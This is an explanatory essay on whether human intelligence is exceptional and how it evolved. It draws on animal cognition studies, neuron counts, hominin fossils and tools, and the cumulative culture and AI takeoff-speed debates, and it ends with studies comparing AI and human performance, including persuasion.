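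However, single tasks strongly affect these averages. About two-thirds of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from social learning, which was tested in three trials. Without it, the averages are about 69% for the children and 49% for the chimpanzees. The tie on causality also results from one task, in which only 23% of the children used a stick to reach a reward, compared with 74% of the chimpanzees. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues therefore mention another possibility, that humans specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. This is close to what Penn and colleagues believe.

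Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Their equal scores on the physical tasks show that humans do not start out with a large lead in them, but an adult human would do much better.

### Self-control and brain size

Another large comparison used only two tasks but covered many more species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes how Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species. In the first task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to reach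 in at the end again instead of grabbing at the visible food.

Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' success, while social group size was not a strong predictor. This suggests continuity, with self-control rising steadily as brains get bigger, but the tasks measure only the ability to hold back a movement, which is much less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The relation with brain size also does not hold when birds are compared with great apes. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds did as well as great apes, whose brains are far larger. Chappell (2016) noted in a commentary, *Bird brains*, that brain size did predict performance among the birds themselves.

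A 2025 paper, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, used MacLean's data to argue for a sharper division. Monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance in the task with the moved food, and the correlation with brain size was significant only in them (p < 0.01, compared with p = 0.71 in other mammals). This would put a break between monkeys and other mammals, well before humans. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison with chance covered 14 species of monkeys and apes but only six other primates, three birds and one rodent. A group of three species can easily miss statistical significance even if its members have some self-control.

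### What a failed test means

Animals can fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* examines whether the cylinder task measures their self-control properly. An animal may also have trouble seeing the cylinder's transparent wall, have little experience with such surfaces or not be very hungry. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton complained that humans get spoken instructions and interact with a familiar species, and said they knew of no test given to adult humans exactly as it is given to animals.

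An animal can also pass a test without having the ability being tested. In the 1910s Basso, a chimpanzee at the Frankfurt zoo, seemed to do arithmetic by picking out cards with the right numbers. When her keeper deliberately thought of wrong answers, she picked those. Further tests showed that she was choosing whichever card he unknowingly looked at. Allen Gardner, who retold the story in his reply to Penn and colleagues, objected that the experimenters in Herrmann's study were in full view of the children and apes. Herrmann and colleagues had considered the related worry that apes might do worse with a human partner. They found no sign of this in earlier studies that used the same social tasks, and the children in their own study were shyer than the apes.

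A pattern of successes and failures within one species is usually more informative than a difference in average scores between two species. A bored baboon would do worse on all trials, so boredom cannot explain why the baboons failed only when the two icons differed. Likewise, a general lack of motivation does not explain why chimpanzees matched children on physical tasks but fell behind on social ones. Difficulty with human partners in particular might explain it, so the objection about the testers matters more for the social results.

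### A scaled-up primate brain

Behaviour is hard to compare, but the brain itself might show whether humans are exceptional. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. Her counts showed that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as big, compared with only about 11 times as big in primates.

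The human brain fits the primate pattern but has an unusually large number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from Herculano-Houzel's group, concludes that the human brain is "not extraordinary" for a primate, since its mass is as expected for its number of neurons and its main parts are in the expected proportions. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review, calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain and reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans.

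The total number of neurons does not by itself determine intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a region important for controlling movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, while the human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion. Neuron counts also make the intelligence of crows less puzzling, because birds' small brains are very densely packed with neurons.

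A brain can also follow the general scaling rules and still differ in its details. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* confirms that the human neocortex is the size expected for a primate brain as large as ours. But it also reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. These percentages come from the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. A 2023 review, *The prefrontal cortex*, finds that what this region does varies along a continuum between monkeys and humans, although working memory is much more developed in humans. The neuron counts therefore make a radical difference very unlikely, but they do not settle whether extra neurons are enough to explain human abilities.

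### How degree could become kind

Penn and colleagues doubt that extra neurons are enough. They point to LISA, a computer model of analogical reasoning, which has to keep track of who does what in a sentence such as "John loves Mary" without confusing the people with their roles. Getting a neural network to do this is difficult, so they think the ability is unlikely to be a by-product of a larger brain. But they do not explain how it evolved. Derek Bickerton compared their hypothesis to the explanation given by a doctor in Molière, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive property".

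The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed an explanation in 2024 that requires no new mechanism. They argue that human brains process more information and share it more widely between systems such as memory, attention and learning, and that this difference of degree produces differences in kind in what humans can do. If comparing two relations requires keeping four objects in mind at once, for example, an animal that can hold only three will never manage it, however long it practises. Room for a fourth object would be a small increase in memory, but it would allow the animal to learn a new type of reasoning.

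Evidence from humans gives this hypothesis some support. Graeme Halford and colleagues noted in their reply to Penn that working memory is the best single predictor of how well people reason, accounting for more than 60% of the variation. The neuron counts also fit the hypothesis. Herrmann's results fit it less well, because a general increase in capacity should have helped the children with quantities and space too. A defender could answer that copying a demonstration needs more capacity than choosing the larger of two piles, because it involves remembering a whole sequence of actions. Testing this would require comparing social and physical tasks that make equal demands on memory.

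A 2026 study, *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, applies the idea to the archaeological record. It estimates that sequences of marks made by Ice Age hunter-gatherers could carry roughly as much information as the earliest precursor of cuneiform writing. But the study compares humans only with other humans, so it cannot show that information capacity is what separates us from apes.

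*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) puts more weight on how a nervous system is organised. It proposes five major transitions in animal evolution, from nerve nets with no centre, like those of jellyfish, to systems that can redirect their own flow of information. Each transition changed which abilities could evolve afterwards. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* summarises the theory and describes *control flow*, the way parts of a nervous system coordinate and influence one another, as especially important. Adding neurons to a nerve net makes it larger but does not create a central place where information from the eyes can be combined with a memory.

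The transitions need not have been sudden improvements in intelligence. Barron and colleagues suggest that natural selection may have favoured a new organisation because it was more efficient or robust, and that the new abilities could have evolved slowly later. Honeybees show how much organisation can achieve with only about a million neurons. They can learn to choose whichever arm of a maze carries the mark they saw at the entrance, and they can transfer this rule to a different sense. The theory is still developing, and a December 2025 paper on early transitions in the evolution of cognition extends the same general approach to the first animals.

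Another recent paper, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), argues against human uniqueness partly on the grounds that microbes can sense changes in their surroundings and coordinate their responses, using electrical properties of the cell membrane that nerve cells later inherited. This is good evidence that human intelligence evolved from much older mechanisms. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the gap in intelligence between microbes and humans, since systems with the same basic components can differ greatly in ability, as a calculator and a supercomputer do even though both use transistors.

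### Continuity of what?

Comparing brains can give a different answer about continuity than comparing abilities. Human brains appear to be continuous with those of other primates in their cells and proportions, but a few human abilities have no close match in any other living species. How to reconcile these findings matters for the singularity argument.

If human intelligence comes entirely from a scaled-up primate brain, it is not a special level, and a somewhat larger system of the same sort should be somewhat more intelligent. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, particular abilities can appear abruptly while capacity grows smoothly, and it may be hard to predict from a system just below a threshold what it will do just above it. If organisation limits intelligence, a system could grow for a long time without gaining a new type of ability, until a redesign makes one possible.

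If culture accounts for most of the difference between human and animal intelligence, the usual scale from mouse to genius is partly misleading, because it compares a chimpanzee's brain with a human brain plus thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Machines that could draw on the same knowledge would get much of that advantage without evolving it themselves.

These possibilities also affect Good's guess that a machine with a "baby Newton" inside it would cost little more than one with an ordinary baby. Humans have about three times as many neurons as the apelike ancestors they evolved from, which is a small increase for computer hardware. If capacity was all that mattered, Good was right to treat the problem as one of money and equipment. If the extra neurons also had to be connected in a new way, engineers will have to discover that design, and the cost of discovering it is much harder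 to predict.

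## Did human intelligence evolve gradually or in a leap?

Thinking leaves no fossils, so the evidence on how human intelligence evolved comes mainly from skulls, which show how large brains were, and stone tools, which show some of what their makers could do. Brains grew over millions of years without a sudden jump, while tools stayed simple for most of that time and then became much more complicated within a few hundred thousand years.

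### Brain size

The earliest hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, had brains of about 350 ml, somewhat smaller than those of today's great apes. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that average brain size in *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age, then shrank more recently. The increase to that peak was fourfold and took about seven million years.

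Researchers disagree about how steadily brain size grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, sorted skulls into blocks of 100,000 years and found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Even the shorter period of growth lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations.

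Some biologists have seen punctuated equilibrium in this record, with short bursts of change, often when a new species splits off, separated by long standstills. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues tested this idea in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) by separating growth within each species from differences between earlier and later species. They used 285 skulls and ran every analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, because the dates, body weights and family relationships of fossils are uncertain. After allowing for body weight, they found that brains grew within species, with no further trend between species. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict its brain size.

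Püschel and colleagues also found that growth was faster in later species. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo sapiens* and fastest in Neanderthals. A 2019 analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, likewise found that growth accelerated.

These results conflict with Gingerich's less than they seem to. *Homo erectus* lived through the second standstill he identified, and its brain grew only slowly, so a slow trend within the species and a standstill in the whole lineage may describe the same fossils. Either way, nobody has found a point at which brains suddenly became much larger.

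That does not rule out a leap in ability, because brain size is a rough guide to ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* mentions *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 ml, close to the size of an ape's, yet it made sophisticated tools.

### Stone tools

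*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to 3.3 million years ago. Simple Oldowan flakes appear by 2.9 million years ago, and Acheulean handaxes about 1.75 million years ago. By about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in South Africa and Kenya were carefully shaping a stone before striking a planned flake from it. Major new techniques often came a million years or more apart. These long waits were probably not caused by hominins repeatedly forgetting how to make tools, since *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that the craft had died out.

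To estimate when tools became too complicated for one person to invent, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared these with the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people in experiments, and random flaking. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that until 1.8 million years ago, tools took one to six steps, no more than in the comparison group. They took four to seven steps over the next 1.2 million years, and five to 18 after about 600,000 years ago.

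The maximum rose by one step in more than a million years and then by eleven in about 600,000 years. This is a jump, but a slow one, since it took about 24,000 generations. The simplest tools hardly changed. People went on making five-step tools alongside the elaborate ones, so a simple tool does not prove that its maker was incapable of making more complex ones.

Experiments on learning support a date in the same period. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, many late Acheulean tools would be difficult or impossible for modern people to learn to make alone or just by watching. Fixing a stone point to a wooden handle with adhesive is especially hard to learn by watching. The change in tools also came soon after the start of Gingerich's second period of brain growth, though the dates are too rough to show which caused the other.

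### The "human revolution"

Many archaeologists once thought the real leap came much later, about 50,000 years ago. They believed that art, ornaments, complex tools and perhaps full language appeared together then, long after people had evolved modern skeletons. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the orthodox version placed this "revolution" in Europe. The archaeologist Richard Klein placed it in Africa and, according to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, attributed it to a favourable mutation that changed the brain.

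McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that people in Africa had assembled modern behaviour gradually, with parts appearing at different places and times. Later finds have mostly supported them. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* lists ochre pigments and shells pierced to be worn as ornaments, beginning around 100,000 years ago, and engraved plaques about 80,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa. Such finds are sparse, and supporters of the late date set a high standard of evidence. One statement of their view, in MIT OpenCourseWare notes, requires "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from sealed layers. This standard protects against wishful interpretation, but it also makes any behaviour that was rare at first look sudden.

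A bigger problem for the mutation theory is that the new behaviour came and went. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that many signs of it appear at African sites 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later return. People are unlikely to have lost a mutation and then regained it. Ziegler, Simon and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change*, found that bursts of innovation in South Africa coincided with rapid shifts to a wetter climate. The wetter climate may have supported larger populations, which can preserve more techniques.

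Toolmaking also didn't change everywhere at once. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* describes Acheulean toolmakers in Ethiopia who kept to their old methods for some 60,000 years after newer ones had appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa. *Continuity of the Middle Stone Age into the Holocene* reports that in parts of Africa a generic Middle Stone Age toolkit, of a kind made since about 300,000 years ago, was still in use after the present warm period began about 11,700 years ago. For thousands of years, its makers had neighbours with very different technology. They were fully modern humans, so their toolkit is weak evidence of how intelligent they were.

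Klein could still be right about a mutation, since a change in the brain's wiring doesn't have to alter the skull. But a mutation is no longer needed to explain the finds, and they don't show a single leap 50,000 years ago.

### How culture accumulates

Many animals learn from one another, but *cumulative* culture also requires each generation to keep what it learned and add to it, until the result is beyond what anyone could invent alone. Researchers often compare this to a ratchet, which does not slip back, because people copy each improvement accurately enough to preserve it until somebody else improves it further.

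Small gains in copying accuracy have a surprisingly large effect on how long a skill survives. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about how suddenly AI might advance, cites work by Lewis and Laland on this. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, errors are half as common, so the skill passes down a chain of learners twice as long on average.

The effect is stronger for skills with many steps. Suppose a learner has a 90% chance of getting each step right, one error ruins the tool, and every toolmaker has two learners. A learner then has a 53% chance of learning to make a six-step tool, so each toolmaker produces 1.06 successors on average and the skill survives. For an 18-step tool the chance is 15%, so each toolmaker produces only 0.3 successors on average and the skill soon dies out. The table shows the longest method that can survive at different levels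 of accuracy.

| Chance of copying each step correctly | Longest method that survives |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 13 steps |
| 97% | 22 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the first row matches the limit in Paige and Perreault's comparison group by coincidence. But they show how a small change in learning can have a large effect. The number of people who can make the 18-step tool shrinks by 4% per generation at 96% accuracy but grows by 16% at 97%. An observer who tested individuals would barely notice the difference between the two populations, but only the first would eventually lose the tool.

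The same thing can happen without any change in individuals. If each toolmaker has three learners instead of two, methods of up to ten steps survive even at 90% accuracy. A larger stock of techniques also gives people more to combine. Going from ten techniques to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

Culture can then change biology. Key reviews experiments in which teaching, especially with language, helped people learn to make stone tools. In a population that depended on tools, natural selection would have favoured better teachers and learners. They could sustain more complicated toolmaking, which would have strengthened the selection. Better food from hunting and butchery may also have provided the energy for larger brains. A feedback loop like this would fit the accelerating brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found, though Key admits that many of the proposed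 loops are conjecture and that it is often unclear which change came first.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues from human evolution that intelligent designers, including machines, should be able to make large and rapid gains if they can improve their own minds. Mutation and natural selection have no foresight, yet within a few million years they turned an apelike ancestor into a species that could go to the Moon, with a brain only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

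He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner. The modest increase in brain size is also evidence against the idea Kurzweil put to Kelly that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation.

Yudkowsky sees no sign that improvement got harder as brains got better, and he argues this from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

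A second argument is based on how mutations spread. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage in reproduction has about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages usually disappear, so the later steps in human evolution must have brought real benefits too.

The accelerating brain growth fits this account, but it measures the resources that went into brains, not the intelligence that resulted. The energy argument also assumes that selection acted on brain size. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for bigger brains. In the model, brains grew because of a genetic link with the development of ovarian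 follicles, under a challenging environment and what looks like cumulative culture. If something like this happened, brain size is a poor guide to how useful extra thinking was.

Culture weakens the second argument as well. A slightly better learner gains little in a group that knows six-step tools but much more in one that knows 18-step tools. Later mutations could therefore have brought large benefits even if each added less to individual intelligence than the one before. Yudkowsky recognises that sexual selection poses a similar problem, because it can disproportionately reward individuals who are only slightly more intelligent than their rivals.

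### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered the argument from evolution in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argues that simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science and accumulating culture, but evolution was not selecting for these abilities. Much of the benefit of culture also goes to the group and to later generations, while selection acts mainly on individuals.

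AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano expects them to find simple, valuable changes early, and usefulness to rise more smoothly as a result. A carmaker that tests only for comfort might see top speed jump from one model to the next, but comfort itself would improve gradually. (He makes a broader case that technology usually develops this way.)

The tool record makes part of this reply harder to accept. Hominins made stone tools for 2.7 million years before the tools became very complicated. According to Key, toolmaking probably influenced the evolution of the hand during that time, so selection for tool use had started long before the jump. Christiano's explanation works better if it is about accurate learning from others. Hominins could pass on short methods even if they copied carelessly, so accurate copying might have helped little until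 something else, such as larger groups or better memory, made longer methods possible.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers this and two other explanations for why chimpanzees never developed advanced culture. It gives a 45% chance that the main reason was a lack of direct selection for cultural skills, 40% that such skills had little use without better general and social abilities, and 15% that they were too complex to evolve without those abilities. The post describes these estimates as very rough. Only the first explanation fits Christiano's reply well. The other two suggest that an ability can become valuable, or possible, quite suddenly once other abilities are in place.

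The post also doubts that AI researchers will find every simple improvement early, since the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. A reader's comment, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. According to the comment, the real issue is whether people would miss similar changes in AI.

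Another difficulty is that people do not design most of an AI model's abilities directly. They choose a training task, often one that is easy to measure, and hope that the resulting skills will be useful elsewhere. Christiano's reply gives a reason to expect smooth progress on the abilities that companies measure, but much less reason to expect it on those they do not measure, which could change as abruptly as a hominin's capacity for culture.

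### Individual brains or shared knowledge?

The economist Robin Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attribute human success mostly to culture. Hanson's list of great accelerations, which Yudkowsky quotes, includes the appearance of humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Farming and industry transformed what people could do, even though their brains had not grown larger. Human genes kept changing after farming began, perhaps faster than before, but Yudkowsky suspects that many of the changes involved things like digesting milk and wheat.

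The evidence from the past 10,000 years favours Hanson and Henrich. Average brain size has fallen since its peak, while human power over the environment has grown enormously. The African toolkits also support their view, since people with equally modern brains lived near one another but used very different technology.

Culture explains the earlier split from other apes less completely. The dolphin Akeakamai and the parrot Alex learned only a limited amount from human teaching, and Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Some biological change must have made human culture possible. No well-defined share of the later gain can be credited to that change, because the gain required both the brain and culture.

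Chollet points out that children who grow up in the wild do not develop normal human abilities. In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky compares this to vision. The visual part of the brain needs light to develop properly because evolution could rely on light being there, not because the ability to see is stored in the light. Similarly, a child's need for culture does not show that human intelligence is mostly in the culture, or that a machine would need the same upbringing.

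If humans owe most of their advantage to crossing a threshold for accumulating knowledge, AI may not be able to repeat the leap, because people already accumulate knowledge and share it with machines. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related analogy, in which evolution created human learning and AI training would likewise create a faster learning process within the AI, whose abilities would then advance rapidly. Human learning could outpace evolution partly because culture began to preserve what individuals had learned, but AI developers already preserve and copy trained models.

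Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly over the threshold. Humans forget, misunderstand one another and take decades to educate, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could share complete skills. He also presents the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little might bring far larger gains than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. The copying example doesn't settle which argument is right. At 99.9% accuracy, methods of up to 692 steps would survive, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether a 692-step method would be ten times as useful as a 68-step one or hardly more useful.

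A group of AI systems could suddenly achieve much more because it had grown or its members had begun to share discoveries better, even if no single model had improved. Tests of individual models would miss this jump, just as tests of individual learners would barely distinguish the population with 97% accuracy from the one with 96%.

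## Are humans near the top of what intelligence can do?

Average human brain size peaked late in the Old Stone Age and has fallen since. If growth stopped because nothing can be much more intelligent than a human, the singularity argument fails at an early step. But growth could also have stopped because larger brains did their owners more harm than good.

### What a bigger brain costs

The brain makes up only about 2% of an adult's weight but uses a large share of the body's energy, so an ancestor with a bigger brain had to find more food, including in bad years. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, which the blood has to carry away. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume producing heat but only four times the surface.

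Birth also limits brain size. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis makes walking upright less efficient. Humans partly get around this by growing most of their brain after birth, but this requires a long and helpless childhood.

Larger brains are also harder to wire. If every neuron connected to every other, 1,000 neurons would need about 500,000 connections and 2,000 neurons would need almost 2 million. Real brains avoid this by keeping most connections local, but distant regions then share less information.

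Long connections are slow as well. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, and in insulated fibres the speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness. If a brain doubled in width and its signals still had to arrive as quickly as before, each long fibre would have to be twice as long and twice as thick, giving it eight times the volume. The brain's volume would also have grown eightfold, so the existing fibres would take up all the new space for wiring and leave none for additional neurons.

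Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, so none of this sets an absolute maximum on brain size. But a bigger brain has to bring benefits that outweigh its drawbacks.

### More of one ability, less of another

Some drugs improve attention or memory a little, and small genetic changes can do the same in mice. If such improvements are easy to make, it is odd that evolution has not already made them. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig proposed an answer in 2011, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* The article compares intelligence to height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. Hills and Hertwig think mental abilities involve similar trade-offs, of two kinds.

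One kind arises within a single task. Attention is useful only up to a point, because a person also has to know when to move on. For example, a berry picker might have a five-minute walk between bushes. After t minutes at a bush, the picker has gathered a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of its berries, so the first few minutes are the most productive. (Hills and Hertwig use this formula with seconds.) Leaving each bush after one minute yields about 4.5 bushes' worth of berries an hour. Leaving after three minutes yields 6.3, and staying for ten yields only 4.0. A drug that made people more persistent would help the one-minute picker and harm the three-minute picker. Hills and Hertwig cite studies in which the stimulants modafinil and amphetamine similarly improved the results of low performers but not of high performers, some of whom got worse.

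The other kind of trade-off is between tasks. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He was bad at recognising faces because he remembered every change of expression and could not pick out what stayed the same.

Suppose two abilities share 100 units of brain tissue, and each ability's score is proportional to the square root of its share. With 50 units each, both score 7.1. Moving 30 units to the first ability raises its score to 8.9 but lowers the other's to 4.5, so the loss is greater than the gain. Any trait that evolution has already balanced should behave this way, which is why Hills and Hertwig consider a drug-enhanced "supermind" extremely unlikely.

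They also say that the human mind is not optimally designed and can be improved. The best balance depends on constraints that have since changed. Most people in rich countries could easily feed a brain that used 10% more energy, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. Evolution also selected for reproduction, so the best balance for a hunter-gatherer with children to feed is probably not the best one for proving theorems.

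### The rise and fall of IQ scores

The history of IQ testing suggests that people in the early twentieth century were not at a biological maximum either. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade during that century, a pattern called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Test makers keep the average at 100 by resetting the scale, which hides the rise. At that rate, scores would rise 30 points in a century, so an average person from the 1920s would score about 70 by the standards of the 2020s.

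Genes do not change that fast, so researchers usually credit longer schooling, better food and less childhood disease. They disagree about how much intelligence itself improved. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles, such as completing a pattern of shapes, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Few people believe that the typical adult of 1920 was as limited as a score of 70 would suggest today. Some of the rise probably comes from familiarity with the kind of thinking the tests require.

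In Norway, Denmark and several other countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. In a 2018 study, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared brothers in Norwegian military records and found both the rise and the fall within families. This rules out the explanation that less intelligent families have more children, and points to some change in schooling, media or other surroundings.

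The reversal of the Flynn effect is poor evidence for a ceiling. Scores that had reached a biological limit would level off, not decline. The Flynn effect also concerns averages, and better schools and food could raise the average a great deal without producing anyone more intelligent than the most intelligent people of 1900.

### Why machines could go higher

Most of the constraints on brains do not apply to machines, or apply at a very different scale. Birth does not limit a computer's size, and its owners can supply millions of times the brain's 20 watts. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could have the same delay from end to end.

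The trade-off in the berry example is harder to escape, because any system with limited time has to decide when to give up. A machine can reduce this trade-off by running one copy that persists and another that moves on. It can also keep a perfect memory in one program and a tool for finding general patterns in another, whereas Shereshevskii could not separate the two.

Chalmers argues that evolution can get stuck on one design when a better one is nearby, because it moves by small steps that each have to be useful at once. Engineers can see a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". More generally, he thinks "it would be surprising if evolution happened to have recently hit" an upper bound on intelligence.

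That remark is about probability, and the fossil record gives it modest support. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size grew fastest in the latest hominin species. If hominins had been approaching a hard limit, extra brain tissue should have brought less and less benefit, and brain growth should have slowed long before it stopped. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, though, so this argument makes a limit at the human level unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

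### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on a scale of intelligence that starts with mice and continues far beyond humans. If so, a machine that reached the lower end of the human range would soon pass the upper end.

The research group AI Impacts (2020) tested this idea by working out how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks.

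| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 33 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The starting dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts machines' entry into the human range at 1957 at the latest, based on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but AI Impacts could not find the graph's sources. An error of a few years would not change a 50-year crossing time much.

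In the board games, programs spent most of their development time crossing the human range, which is the opposite of what we would expect if that range were narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that programs took less than ten years to reach beginner level, more than 33 more to pass the best humans in 1994, and another 13 to reach perfect play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives at most 19 years to reach beginner level and more than 30 more to pass the best humans.

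In image classification, by contrast, computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person at naming what is in a photograph, but only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Training adds little because nearly everyone has practised recognising objects since infancy, whereas a chess beginner has hardly practised at all.

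A beginner and a world champion have brains of about the same size, and much of the gap in their performance comes from years of study. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that human brains are all much alike, even though human performance varies enormously. A machine that learned much faster than people might go from beginner to champion level quickly, because it would not need those years of study.

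The number of years it takes to cross a range of ability is also an imperfect measure of how wide that range is. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 33 million in 50 years. Chess programs benefited from all of that growth and from better software. A field in which spending and computing power grew faster could cross an equally wide range in much less time.

### The claim that people are already near the limit

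In some tasks, it is impossible to do much better than a competent human. A child who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose, even to a superintelligence. Draughts also has a ceiling, which programs reached in 2007, and the best human players were not far below it. Chess had far more room above human play, and the strongest programs are now rated several hundred Elo points higher on rating lists than any human in history.

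In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is the exception, because machines win at it by calculating faster than people and few real-world tasks require such speed. In many other tasks, they write, performance is limited by "irreducible error", the random part of the outcome that no forecaster or planner could remove.

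They name two tasks at which they think trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

These predictions are useful because evidence could prove them wrong. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, treats both as already false or soon to be false, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

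### Persuasion

The largest test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), included 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with participants who chatted about something unrelated.

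| Persuader | Shift (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

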